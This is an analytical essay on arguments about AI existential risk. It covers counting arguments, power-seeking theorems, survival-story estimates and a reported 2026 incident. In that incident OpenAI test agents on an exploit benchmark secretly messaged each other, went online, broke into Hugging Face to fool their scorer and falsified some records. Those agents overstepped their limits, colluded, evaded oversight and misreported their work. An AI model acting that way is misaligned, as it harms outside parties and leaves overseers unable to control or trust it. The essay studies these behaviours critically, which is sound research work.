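Suppose someone lists 1,000 goals that an AI could have, and 999 of them are harmful. If each is equally likely, the chance of a harmful goal is 99.9 percent. Someone else who knows the same things about the system lists two possibilities: it learned the goal its developers intended, or it didn't. If these are equally likely and every unintended goal is harmful, the chance of a harmful goal is 50 percent.

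The same problem arises outside AI. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and we know nothing else about them. If every length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides of 1 centimetre or less. But we could just as well assume that every volume up to 8 cubic centimetres is equally likely. Cubes with sides of 1 centimetre or less have volumes of 1 cubic centimetre or less, so they would then make up one eighth of the total. Since we know nothing else about the factory, we have no basis for choosing between these answers.

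Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject a counting argument that they attribute to a report by Joe Carlsmith. The argument concerns schemers, which are AI systems that plan to escape and gain power while deceiving people into thinking they share our interests. A schemer could have many different final goals, whereas a system that isn't scheming must have benign motives, so there seem to be more possible schemers. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no good reason to apply the principle of indifference to an AI's goals at all.

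They also doubt goal realism, their name for the view that AI systems have inner goals separate from their behaviour. Belrose later explained that this was a second argument, meant for readers who still wanted to save some form of indifference. She thought the best hope of saving it was to combine goal realism with the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted principle, which applies indifference only to whatever is most basic in explaining the rest. If a system's goals cause its behaviour, perhaps we should count goals. But if "goal" only summarises how the system behaves, a long list of goals is no more basic than a short one.

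### What training does to a count

Developers do not pick goals out of a hat. Training favours some goals over others, and a goal's probability depends on how strongly training favours it. In the list of 1,000 goals, suppose training is *w* times as likely to produce the one benign goal as to produce any particular harmful one. The probability of the benign goal is then

*w* ÷ (*w* + 999).

If *w* is 1, this is 0.1 percent, as in the original count. If *w* is 999, it is 50 percent, and if *w* is about 99,000, it is 99 percent. We can use the length of the list to work out how large *w* would have to be for us to feel safe, but not how large it actually is.

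Training already produces factors larger than 99,000. Belrose and Pope compare scheming with overfitting, which happens when a network fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. A network that has learned to label pictures as cats or dogs could label twenty new pictures in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, ways, and only one is completely right. A counting argument would imply that the network will almost certainly make mistakes and do no better than chance. But a network that is right 97 percent of the time will label all twenty correctly slightly more than half the time. Its training has made the right labeling over a million times as likely as the average wrong one.

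One reader made the good objection that networks avoid overfitting because researchers worked hard to find methods that prevent it. Expecting overfitting before then would not have been foolish, and nobody has yet found the corresponding methods for preventing scheming. Researchers can also detect overfitting by testing a network on pictures they kept out of its training. A schemer might behave perfectly in a test like that, so developers would find it harder to learn from their mistakes. The comparison with overfitting shows that the count is a poor guide to what training produces, but not that training will give AIs the goals we want as reliably as it has taught networks to classify new pictures.

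Other readers gave up the strict version of the counting argument, in which all goals are equally likely, but defended a hazier one: many different goals would lead a system to do well in training, so it would be surprising if training nearly always found the one the developers wanted. One of these readers thought this was still only weak evidence for scheming. Another complained that Belrose and Pope's title claimed too much by saying "no evidence", and Belrose answered that the phrase was fine when the evidence was negligible. But the hazier version does give some reason to doubt a developer who is 99.9 percent sure that its system has the intended goal and can't say how training picked out that goal.

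People on both sides can accept that goals are not random. Training might favour harmful goals, for example if people reward a system for answers that please them and it learns to manipulate them. If the counting argument fails, neither harmful nor benign goals are the default assumption, so pessimists and developers both have to explain how training shapes goals.

### Power as a means to almost any goal

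Instrumental convergence is another argument that harm is likely rather than merely possible. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues as a means to its final goal, and some instrumental goals are useful for many different final goals. A robot that has been destroyed, for example, can't fetch anything. Bostrom and others therefore expect capable agents with very different final goals to seek survival, resources and information, and to prevent anyone from changing their final goals. Many of these instrumental goals count as forms of power.

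This would make the set of harmful goals much larger than it looks. A system with the goal of calculating the digits of pi doesn't aim to harm people, but more computers would always help it, and it might resist attempts to turn it off. The theorem prover from the earlier example was harmless only because its goal had a limit.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out the other premises needed in the argument for catastrophe. Even if agents tend to seek power by default, developers might train the tendency out of them, so one premise is that developers can't be very confident, before they release a system, that they have done this. The orthogonality thesis gives this premise some support, because it means that intelligence alone does not guarantee an aversion to power. But the argument also requires that giving a system the right values is hard, or at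 least that it is hard to know whether one has succeeded. The last premise is that a superhuman agent seeking power would be catastrophic for us. Tarsney defends only the claim about the default tendency. He isn't sure how much weight to give the whole argument, because he thinks it is unclear whether training out bad tendencies will be hard.

#### What Tarsney proves

Two philosophers had already challenged the claim that agents tend to seek power by default. According to Tarsney, J. Dmitri Gallow thinks that some instrumental goals are convergent but that power is not one of them. David Thorstad examined several theorems about power-seeking and argued that they do not show what people thought they showed. Tarsney points out that the theorems rely on specific assumptions about agents' goals or surroundings. One theorem, for instance, concerns an agent that moves resources between separate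 regions according to fixed rules. Gallow and Thorstad place the burden of proof on pessimists, as in a debate. Tarsney says they mainly find that the claim lacks support and do not try to prove that agents won't seek power.

Tarsney tries to meet it with fewer assumptions. He considers an agent that always chooses whatever has the highest expected value by its own standards, and supposes that we know almost nothing about what it values. He models this ignorance by assuming that its goals come from a random process that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of preferences, and almost never produces an agent that doesn't care what happens. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes.

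For example, suppose a light can turn red, blue or green, and the agent has one favourite colour. Behind door A is a switch that can produce any of the three. The switch behind door B can produce only red or blue. If the favourite is green, which has a probability of one third, the agent chooses A. Otherwise the doors are equally good and it may as well toss a coin. The probability that it chooses A is

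1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

We can predict that the agent will probably choose the more powerful door even if we don't know its favourite colour. The prediction is stronger if one door gives the agent more control whichever colour it prefers. Suppose the switches are unreliable. The agent gets the colour it chooses 90 percent of the time behind door A and 60 percent of the time behind door B, and the other two colours are equally likely when a switch fails. Then any agent that cares about the colour will choose A, and it will accept at least a small risk to get there. Tarsney proves general versions of both results.

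Gallow warned that power is trivially useful if we define it as being better at getting what you want. Tarsney replies that even simple results can be informative, for example by explaining why an agent would give something up for power. But he admits that real choices rarely look like the ones with the doors. Most ways of gaining power require an agent to give up some other option, such as a quiet life, so neither choice includes everything the other offers.

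He also proves that no ranking of situations by power can always predict which one an agent with random goals will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to boost it, because that gives it a 3/12 chance of getting it, compared with 1/9 if it rules out another. An agent that is happy with anything except one outcome prefers to rule that one out, because boosting another would leave a 1/12 chance of getting the one it doesn't want. So we can't say which option gives more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, until we know something about the agent's goals.

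#### When the result matters

Tarsney thinks his positive results matter most if AI agents have a good chance of gaining absolute power, or something close to it. An agent that could bring about almost anything would have little reason to prefer another position, whatever its goals, although what it would have to risk or give up to get there might still deter it. If AI agents instead operate in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't control everything and grabbing power is risky, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what they will do.

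More power for an AI does not always mean less for us. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But the argument for catastrophe is about agents that want different things and won't defer to each other, and in those cases one agent can have the power to get its way only if the others lack the power to stop it.

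More basically, Tarsney has not argued that real systems' goals are anything like random. He says they might predictably leave a system uninterested in power, or be so close to ours that its power would do no harm. If we apply his results to real systems by assuming random goals, we are back to the counting argument and its problem. We can avoid this by starting with the goals that training seems likely to produce and asking whether power would help with each of them. For instance, an AI worker that wants to increase its company's profits plainly has some use for money and computers. We would still have to ask how much of them it would want and what it would be willing to do to get them.

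### Premises for destruction and stories of survival

Even if people had good estimates for all of this, they could still disagree about who has to defend them, because there are two ways to set out the calculation.

The traditional way, which Carlsmith used in a 2022 report on power-seeking AI, lists premises that together imply a catastrophe and asks how probable they are. Here is an invented example. There is an 80 percent chance that someone builds an extremely powerful AI. If so, there is a 50 percent chance that its goals give it a reason to seize control. If they do, there is a 50 percent chance that developers fail to notice in time, and if they fail, there is a 50 percent chance that it succeeds and destroys humanity. The probability of catastrophe is

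0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10 percent.

A sceptic who hears this can say that one of the premises is speculative, and leave it to the pessimist to defend it.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the method round. They ask how humanity could survive, and say openly that this "puts the burden of proof on risk-skeptics". They describe four survival stories:

- **Technical plateau:** science never produces an extremely powerful AI.
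- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would produce one.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** some AI systems do have the goal of destroying us, but we can reliably detect and disable them.

In these estimates, "survive" means surviving for a few thousand years. Humanity counts as destroyed if it becomes extinct, if its population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. It does not count as destroyed if AI systems rule the world but people remain free in their private lives. This outcome is broader than extinction, and the period is longer than most forecasts cover, so the figures are not comparable with estimates of the chance of extinction by 2050.

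#### Objections to each story

Cappelen and colleagues argue against a technical plateau on the grounds that AI systems could help to improve AI, with each improvement speeding up the next. Even without superintelligence, millions of AIs as capable as humans could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and many weapons. Some critics say present methods will never produce such systems, but Cappelen and colleagues reply that this may be a reason to expect a delay of decades rather than millennia.

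A ban would have to hold worldwide even though every country and company would gain by breaking it. An accident is probably more likely than reflection to bring one about. The Hindenburg disaster, for example, ended the development of airships. But cars kill over a million people a year, and nobody has banned them.

They set a low bar for alignment, requiring only that an AI have no reason to destroy us. Such an AI might care only about obscure questions in mathematics. They argue that this outcome is unlikely, but they don't rely on counting possible goals. They say that AI systems do not form goals at random, and that this is part of the problem. Companies want AI workers that will put the company's interests above other people's, and such workers can be expected to come into conflict with some humans. If a company accidentally built an AI that left the Earth without bothering anyone, its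 engineers would build another one that they could use.

Oversight has to work for a very long time. If the chance of a dangerous system getting past every safeguard were one in a thousand each year, the chance of getting through 3,000 years would be 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5 percent. This invented figure shows why Cappelen and colleagues want nearly perfect safety, but it assumes the yearly risk never falls. If the risk halved every century, the chance of survival would be about 82 percent. They reply that safety will not improve so smoothly, because new abilities will sometimes appear before anyone knows how to control them, and enough of these dangerous periods could still destroy us. Their pessimism about oversight therefore depends on how often such periods occur and how bad they are, which they don't estimate.

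#### What the estimates add up to

If these are the only ways to survive, humanity is destroyed only when all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues therefore multiply the probability that the first fails by the probability that the second fails given that the first did, and so on. They do this for several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
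|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The middle columns give each story's chance of success if the earlier ones have failed. For the moderate optimist, each story fails half the time, so the chance of destruction is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 6.25 percent. For the pessimist, each fails 90 percent of the time, so the chance is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 65.6 percent. The pessimist gives each story one-ninth of the strong optimist's chance of success, which makes the pessimist's chance of destruction 6,561 times as high.

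Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures and conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". They support this with another calculation. If there is an 80 percent chance that one of the plateaus saves us, there is still a 20 percent chance that powerful AI arrives. Alignment or oversight would then have to save us at least 75 percent of the time to keep the overall risk under 5 percent.

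The 5 percent figure is not very secure, though. An optimist who gives each story a 55 percent chance gets about 4 percent, and it would be hard to show that 50 percent is reasonable but 55 percent is not. The calculation is a stronger argument against someone who thinks the risk is negligible. To get the risk down to one in a thousand, that person must give each of the four stories about an 82 percent chance, or be nearly certain of one of them.

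### Who has to supply the numbers

The arithmetic doesn't favour the survival stories over the traditional method. Cappelen and colleagues note that denying any premise in an earlier argument of Dung's gives a survival story. The same is true of the invented example, where denying that someone builds an extremely powerful AI gives the plateau story, which has a 20 percent chance. Multiplying the chances that each survival story fails gives 10 percent again, because each story fails when the original premise holds.

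Refuting the premise that an AI will have harmful goals amounts to defending a story of survival only if the sceptic shows that the goals will probably be harmless. A sceptic who shows only that nobody has given a good reason to expect harmful goals leaves the probability of such goals unchanged. That can look like a victory in the traditional debate about destruction, but in the debate about survival the sceptic obviously has more to do.

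This usefully corrects sceptics who treat a gap in a pessimist's argument as evidence of safety. But the burden of proof depends on what each side claims, so only sceptics who predict that humanity will survive need to give Cappelen and colleagues a survival story.

The commentators on the paper disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Vredenburgh thinks the focus on survival shifts it onto people who are confident that humanity will survive. Dung thinks this focus shows that the burden falls on neither side in particular, because it is hard to argue convincingly for either outcome, and that each side should be confident only once it has strong arguments. Dung's view fits the arithmetic better, because anyone who gives an estimate, whether 6 percent or 66 percent, has given four numbers and owes reasons for all of them.

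#### Missing stories

Dung's main objection is that the list may be incomplete. For example, many superhuman AIs, some or all with goals that conflict with ours, could keep each other in check so that none can take over. The list omits this possibility, which involves no plateau, no human oversight, and AIs that are not all aligned. If a person has never considered it, it can't have affected their estimates. If it has a 50 percent chance of saving us when the other four stories have failed, the moderate optimist's risk falls from 6.25 percent to about 3.1 percent.

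Dung says that adding a fifth story called "anything else" doesn't help, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. He therefore treats the survival method's estimate as an upper bound on the risk. The traditional method gives a lower bound, since it may leave out ways for humanity to be destroyed. He recommends using both. If someone's lower bound is 15 percent and their upper bound is 6 percent, they have made a mistake.

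Cappelen and colleagues accept in their reply that their method gives an upper bound, and they are happy to add Dung's scenario as a fifth story. But they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The friend could stay away for a reason you hadn't considered, but that would be odd.

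The comparison is too generous. We know why people miss parties because we have seen many people miss them, but nobody has seen a civilization survive or fail to survive the arrival of superintelligence. Dung found a plausible story of survival soon after the paper appeared, which suggests there may be more. There may also be more stories of destruction, so this uncertainty does not favour the optimists.

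Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that if we are completely indifferent, the probability of destruction is higher than it first seems, because of how the layers of safety relate to each other. The counting argument's problem comes up here too. If we treat success and failure as equally likely at each of the four stages, the risk of destruction is 6.25 percent. But the model has five possible endings, one for each survival story and one in which humanity is destroyed. If we treat those as equally likely, the risk is 20 percent. So the moderate optimist's 50 percent needs to be justified, because it isn't a neutral starting point.

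#### Whether conflict means destruction

Svarc (2025) makes a more direct challenge in *Defending Alignment*, denying that Cappelen and colleagues have given good reasons to doubt the alignment story. He points out that countries have conflicting goals and put some people's welfare above others', but that this alone doesn't show they will destroy humanity. We would want an explanation of how the conflict leads to destruction, for example through nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them.

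Svarc makes a similar point about instrumental convergence. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always pursue more, however much he has. An AI might have many goals, including a desire to avoid violence or to defer to people. Svarc says that predicting humanity's destruction requires the much stronger premise that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power is the AI's best option even if doing so destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues did not defend that premise.

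He is also unimpressed by their evidence that present alignment methods fail. One of their sources describes a language model that had learned to ask the user at least one question before working out a sum, even when it had all the information it needed. The model did learn the wrong thing, but that is far from learning a goal of destroying humanity.

In their reply to Svarc, Cappelen and colleagues say they never claimed to have proved that alignment would fail, only to have given reasons for lowering its probability. They are sympathetic to the comparison with countries, but argue that countries deter each other because each can do the other serious damage, whereas humans may not be able to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They add that over thousands of years even countries might cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. On power, they suggest that an AI would be more dangerous if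 people treated it badly, for example by constantly replacing it and frustrating its goals. They also cite newer research in which models appeared to deceive their developers.

This is a reasonable defence of a modest claim. They say they need instrumental convergence only to take "a few percentage points" off the probability of alignment. But that concedes a good deal to Svarc. In the moderate optimist's calculation, lowering that probability from 50 to 45 percent raises the risk of destruction from 6.25 to about 6.9 percent. Instrumental convergence would need to have a much larger effect to make catastrophe likely by itself.

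#### One release or all of them

Vredenburgh thinks the model leaves out dangers that build up gradually. A financial crisis can happen because banks have become dependent on each other and keep too little cash, so a shock that they could once have absorbed brings many of them down. No single powerful bank has to set out to wreck the economy. If AI weakens political, economic and military systems in this way, it could lead to catastrophe even if no AI is powerful enough to take over. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they would not call this a technical plateau, because AI that can destroy humanity over hundreds of years is powerful enough to count.

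When danger builds up gradually, it also matters whether we assess each release or the whole series. Suppose developers release 100 systems, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. A developer can truthfully say that its own release adds only 0.1 percent to the risk, but the chance that at least one release causes a catastrophe is about 9.5 percent. A rule that forbids only substantial risks might allow every release if officials assess them one at a time, but forbid the series if they assess it as a whole. Vredenburgh sees no obvious way to decide which approach officials should take. Cappelen and colleagues answer that each year of development makes later development more likely, because people come to depend on AI, so the risk from a single step should include some of the risk from the steps it leads to.

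## What the behaviour of existing systems adds

A philosophical argument can show that an AI system could have harmful goals, but how likely that is depends on how real systems turn out. In 2023 there was little direct evidence about this. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found many cases of systems that satisfied an objective as written but not its purpose. In one, a healthcare program trained to predict the cost of patients' care rated Black patients as less sick than they were, because hospitals had spent less on them. Hadshar found no public example of a misaligned system seeking power, and she called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". She also interviewed researchers who worked on existential risk, and several said that observed cases were only a small part of their reasons for worrying.

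There is now much more to observe. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company.

### Can happen, likely to happen, will get worse

Suppose a lift falls with people inside. If nobody sabotaged it, we know that lifts of that design can fall. To say how likely a fall is, we need to know how many journeys such lifts make and whether the owner maintained this one in the usual way. To predict whether lifts in a much taller building will fall, we need to know why this one fell and whether they share the fault. They might be safer if engineers have learned from the accident.

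People often conclude from something an AI system has done that such behaviour is possible, that it is likely, and that more capable systems will show it too. One case is enough to show that the behaviour is possible, as long as we have described it correctly. This takes care, because a system that misread its instructions might do the same damage as one that knowingly ignored them. To show that the behaviour is likely, we need to count the occasions on which it could have happened, under conditions like those we want to predict. To extend the conclusion to more capable systems, we need a cause and a reason to think that it will persist as systems improve. Hadshar cites one experiment that bears on more capable systems, in which designers gave game-playing and similar agents slightly wrong goals. The more capable agents departed further from what the designers wanted, sometimes very suddenly.

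A good prediction of misbehaviour is not enough to predict catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the path from a local failure to extinction into steps: the harm has to spread, attempts to stop it have to fail, and the survivors have to be unable to recover. Each step needs its own argument, and evidence for one doesn't automatically support the others.

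### The Hugging Face incident

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure how well an AI system can exploit flaws in software. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on it, each a running copy of a model that could use tools. Some ran for days. OpenAI had switched off certain commercial safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But according to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents found ways to leave each other messages and to get online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July.

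OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR (an organisation that evaluates AI systems) and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Around 95 percent of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

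The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and many noted that the attack was outside their task. One gave this reason for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to some data. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

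OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR judges that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. They had found another way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got them, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer.

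METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, 66 in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping their peers. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them.

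If the figure of 66 is roughly right, it is a modest real example of instrumental convergence, since access to more computers was useful to agents with many different tasks. But some agents ran experiments to help the others, giving up their own chance of passing, so the agents were not simply maximising their own scores.

The incident shows that a developer can unintentionally train systems that knowingly exceed their instructions, cooperate in doing so and harm an outsider. It also shows that the developer can miss what is happening. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm about earlier activity of this kind on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

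METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something much worse to pass their tests, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine such questions after incidents, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### From 700 agents to a rate

It is hard to say how likely an agent was to join the attack. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, an invented figure consistent with "tens of thousands", the 700 that took part were 3.5 percent of the total, but that total includes many agents that never found the message board and so had no attack to join. METR also looked at 533 agents that had already found each other, having been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 percent of those took part.

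The 700 agents are also not 700 independent pieces of evidence. Nearly all were copies of one model, and they read each other's messages, so a single discovery could lead hundreds of agents to join in.

The rate also depended on the task. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These were 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in.

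Customers use these models under different conditions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave a model the instructions and software from its products, and found that the tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence that the 3.5 percent rate doesn't carry over to ordinary use, but it isn't evidence that the rate there is negligible. A hundredth of 3.5 percent is 0.035 percent, or 350 cases in every million runs, and customers may start many runs. The result also comes from the developer and concerns only one kind of task.

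OpenAI traces the behaviour to training, where some tasks were accidentally impossible because a tool was missing or a file was out of reach. Agents that got round the obstacle in an unintended way sometimes received a reward, which made them more likely to try again. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed out-of-bounds parts of their environment more often as training went on. Future models will have the same fault if developers keep making this mistake, but developers can correct it. OpenAI says it now looks for such behaviour during training and discourages it.

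### Christiano and Breakthrough Journal on the same events

Paul Christiano helped to invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He discussed the incident in his Hinton Lectures in November 2026, speaking only for himself. The published version, from Christiano and Wiblin, opens with a summary that describes the hack as following "almost the same arc" as an attempt by AI to take over. It differed mainly in that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control.

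Those are large omissions. A shoplifter and an armed robber both study a shop, enter it and leave with the goods, but most shoplifters never become armed robbers. METR's findings also suggest that the agents were a long way from the first missing step, because they often reasoned about getting past automated checks but very rarely about deceiving people. Christiano therefore needs a reason to expect later systems to take both steps. The summary's reason is that training produces models that pursue high scores, and that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. If so, OpenAI's corrections might hide the problem. Experiments can test this claim about how training works.

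In an interview before the lectures, Christiano was more cautious in reasoning from such incidents to future systems. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* quotes him as saying that the incidents had done "very small-scale harms", and that with very powerful systems "you might see irreversible harms". "Might" expresses only a possibility, but in the lectures he also gave probabilities and dates, as Caplan had asked Yudkowsky to do. Christiano sees a "high risk" that within three years AI systems will be in charge the way humans are now, and as hard for any of us to stop as the US military. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would expect something like a coin flip. He adds that any such number is a subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model behind it and no set of past cases to compare.

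Some of Christiano's evidence concerns AI's abilities rather than its goals. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he told his audience that AI had produced more progress in mathematics during October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if AI research sped up in the same way. Developers would then have less time to find and correct bad goals, but the speed itself wouldn't make the goals bad. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) notes that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture is close to the one he might have drawn in 2016, so the incident may have confirmed his view more than it formed it.

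*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal the same month, interprets the events very differently. It sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They used tactics that training had rewarded, many of which human hackers have used for decades, and OpenAI had given them impossible tasks, huge computing budgets and a badly secured environment. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account seems to have had a similar impression, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

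This is a fair description of how the behaviour arose, and it is compatible with the pessimists' explanation. Many of them also expect training to reward the wrong thing and systems to carry what they have learned into new situations. The healthcare program harmed patients without having a will. If a future system disabled a hospital's computers because training had rewarded something similar, its lack of a will would not make the patients any safer.

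Breakthrough Journal also calls misalignment an incoherent concept, since people use the word both for a model that follows instructions to make a bioweapon and for one that breaks its instructions by hacking a website. But a developer can want a system that refuses to make weapons and does its other work honestly, and either failure would depart from what that developer intended.

The article's strongest point is that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. It says that every prominent incident has involved tests designed to push models to their limits, and compares these to test flights, in which engineers strain an aircraft to learn when it will fail. But a test flight that damages somebody else's property has gone wrong, even if the engineers learn from it. The article gives good reason not to treat the agents' behaviour as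 typical of products on sale, but it is less reassuring about the research that produces those products. In May 2026, two months before the attack, OpenAI's agents were already trying to get round restrictions during ordinary training tasks, one of which was to complete a spreadsheet.

### How much a passed test can prove

Developers' own findings in September 2026 were mixed. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in its new model, Claude Opus 5.5, as low. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

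The earlier calculation about passed tests assumed that benign systems never fail. Suppose instead that aligned systems pass 99 percent of the time, and that before testing an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a system is misaligned. If misaligned systems pass 90 percent of the time, the probability that a system is misaligned after it passes is

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.092, or 9.2 percent.

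She has learned almost nothing. If misaligned systems pass only 20 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 2.2 percent. In either case, a failure would change her mind much more.

| Misaligned systems that pass | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Chance of misalignment after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.2% | 52.6% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 89.9% |

So even a poor test can give a developer strong evidence for withdrawing a system that fails it.

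Running more tests helps only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose the system passes ten tests of the poorer kind. If the results are independent, the official's estimate falls to about 4.1 percent. But if misaligned systems pass because they can tell they're being tested, those that pass the first will probably pass the other nine, and her estimate will stay near 10 percent.

Danaher's argument about the treacherous turn depended on systems that could tell when they were being tested, and researchers have since measured this ability. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50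 percent, and the human comparison group reached 92 percent. Models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on conversations. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, so the official can't infer from these figures what share of misaligned systems would pass. But the figures do make it unsafe to assume that the share is low. Developers have also released far more capable models since then.

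The Hugging Face agents knew that they were in a test and adapted to it, though they misjudged how it worked. METR examined the records of roughly 1,300 agents and found that at least 96 had falsified parts of theirs, apparently all in small trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. The agents were nonetheless very open in their written reasoning, perhaps because they did not expect the scorer to read it. For now, a test that also examines this reasoning may catch many systems that would pass a test of their actions alone, but it would lose that advantage if systems learned to keep their plans out of what they write.

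### An example in place of a thought experiment

The Hugging Face agents are a good counterexample to a developer's claim that its training method would never produce harmful goals. Unlike Bostrom's imagined paperclip maker, they are a real case. According to METR, OpenAI had not built the research model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour, yet copies of it pursued an aim that OpenAI did not intend and harmed another company in the process.

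It is less clear how much the incident should change an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. In an earlier invented example, the chance of catastrophe was 10 percent, based partly on a 50 percent chance that developers would fail to notice a dangerous system in time. Someone who learns that OpenAI missed the attack for a week might raise that 50 percent to 70, which would make the chance of catastrophe 14 percent. But OpenAI also says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Someone impressed by this might instead lower the 50 percent to 30, which would make the chance of catastrophe 6 percent. However, OpenAI already knew the course of the attack when it made that claim,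 so the claim is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch a new one.

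## How the size of the loss changes who must give evidence

An official who estimates the chance of catastrophe at 6 or 14 percent still has to decide whether that risk is too high, which depends on what people stand to gain and lose.

### The highest acceptable risk

Suppose that releasing a system brings a gain of *B* if all goes well and a loss of *L* if it causes a catastrophe, and that never releasing it changes nothing. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of release (the average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities) is

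(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*.

This is above zero only if

*p* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*).

If the loss is as big as the gain, release is worthwhile at any risk below 50 percent. If the loss is 999 times the gain, the risk must be below 0.1 percent.

Now imagine an official whose estimate of *p*, before anyone has given her any evidence about the system, is 2 percent.

| Loss compared with gain | Highest acceptable risk | Her decision if nobody gives evidence |
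|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Allow release |
| 9 times as big | 10% | Allow release |
| 99 times as big | 1% | Refuse |
| 999 times as big | 0.1% | Refuse |

When the loss is 9 times the gain, a critic who wants to stop the release has to raise the decision-maker's estimate of the probability of loss above 10 percent. When the loss is 999 times the gain, a developer who wants to go ahead has to bring that estimate below 0.1 percent. The larger loss moves the decision burden from the critic to the developer, even without new evidence about the system.

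Her starting estimate matters just as much. If it were one in a million, she would allow release in all four cases, and the critic would always carry the burden of proof. She can't get that estimate from a possibility argument, which shows only that *p* is above zero. She needs evidence to find out whether *p* is below the level at which the stakes would let her allow release.

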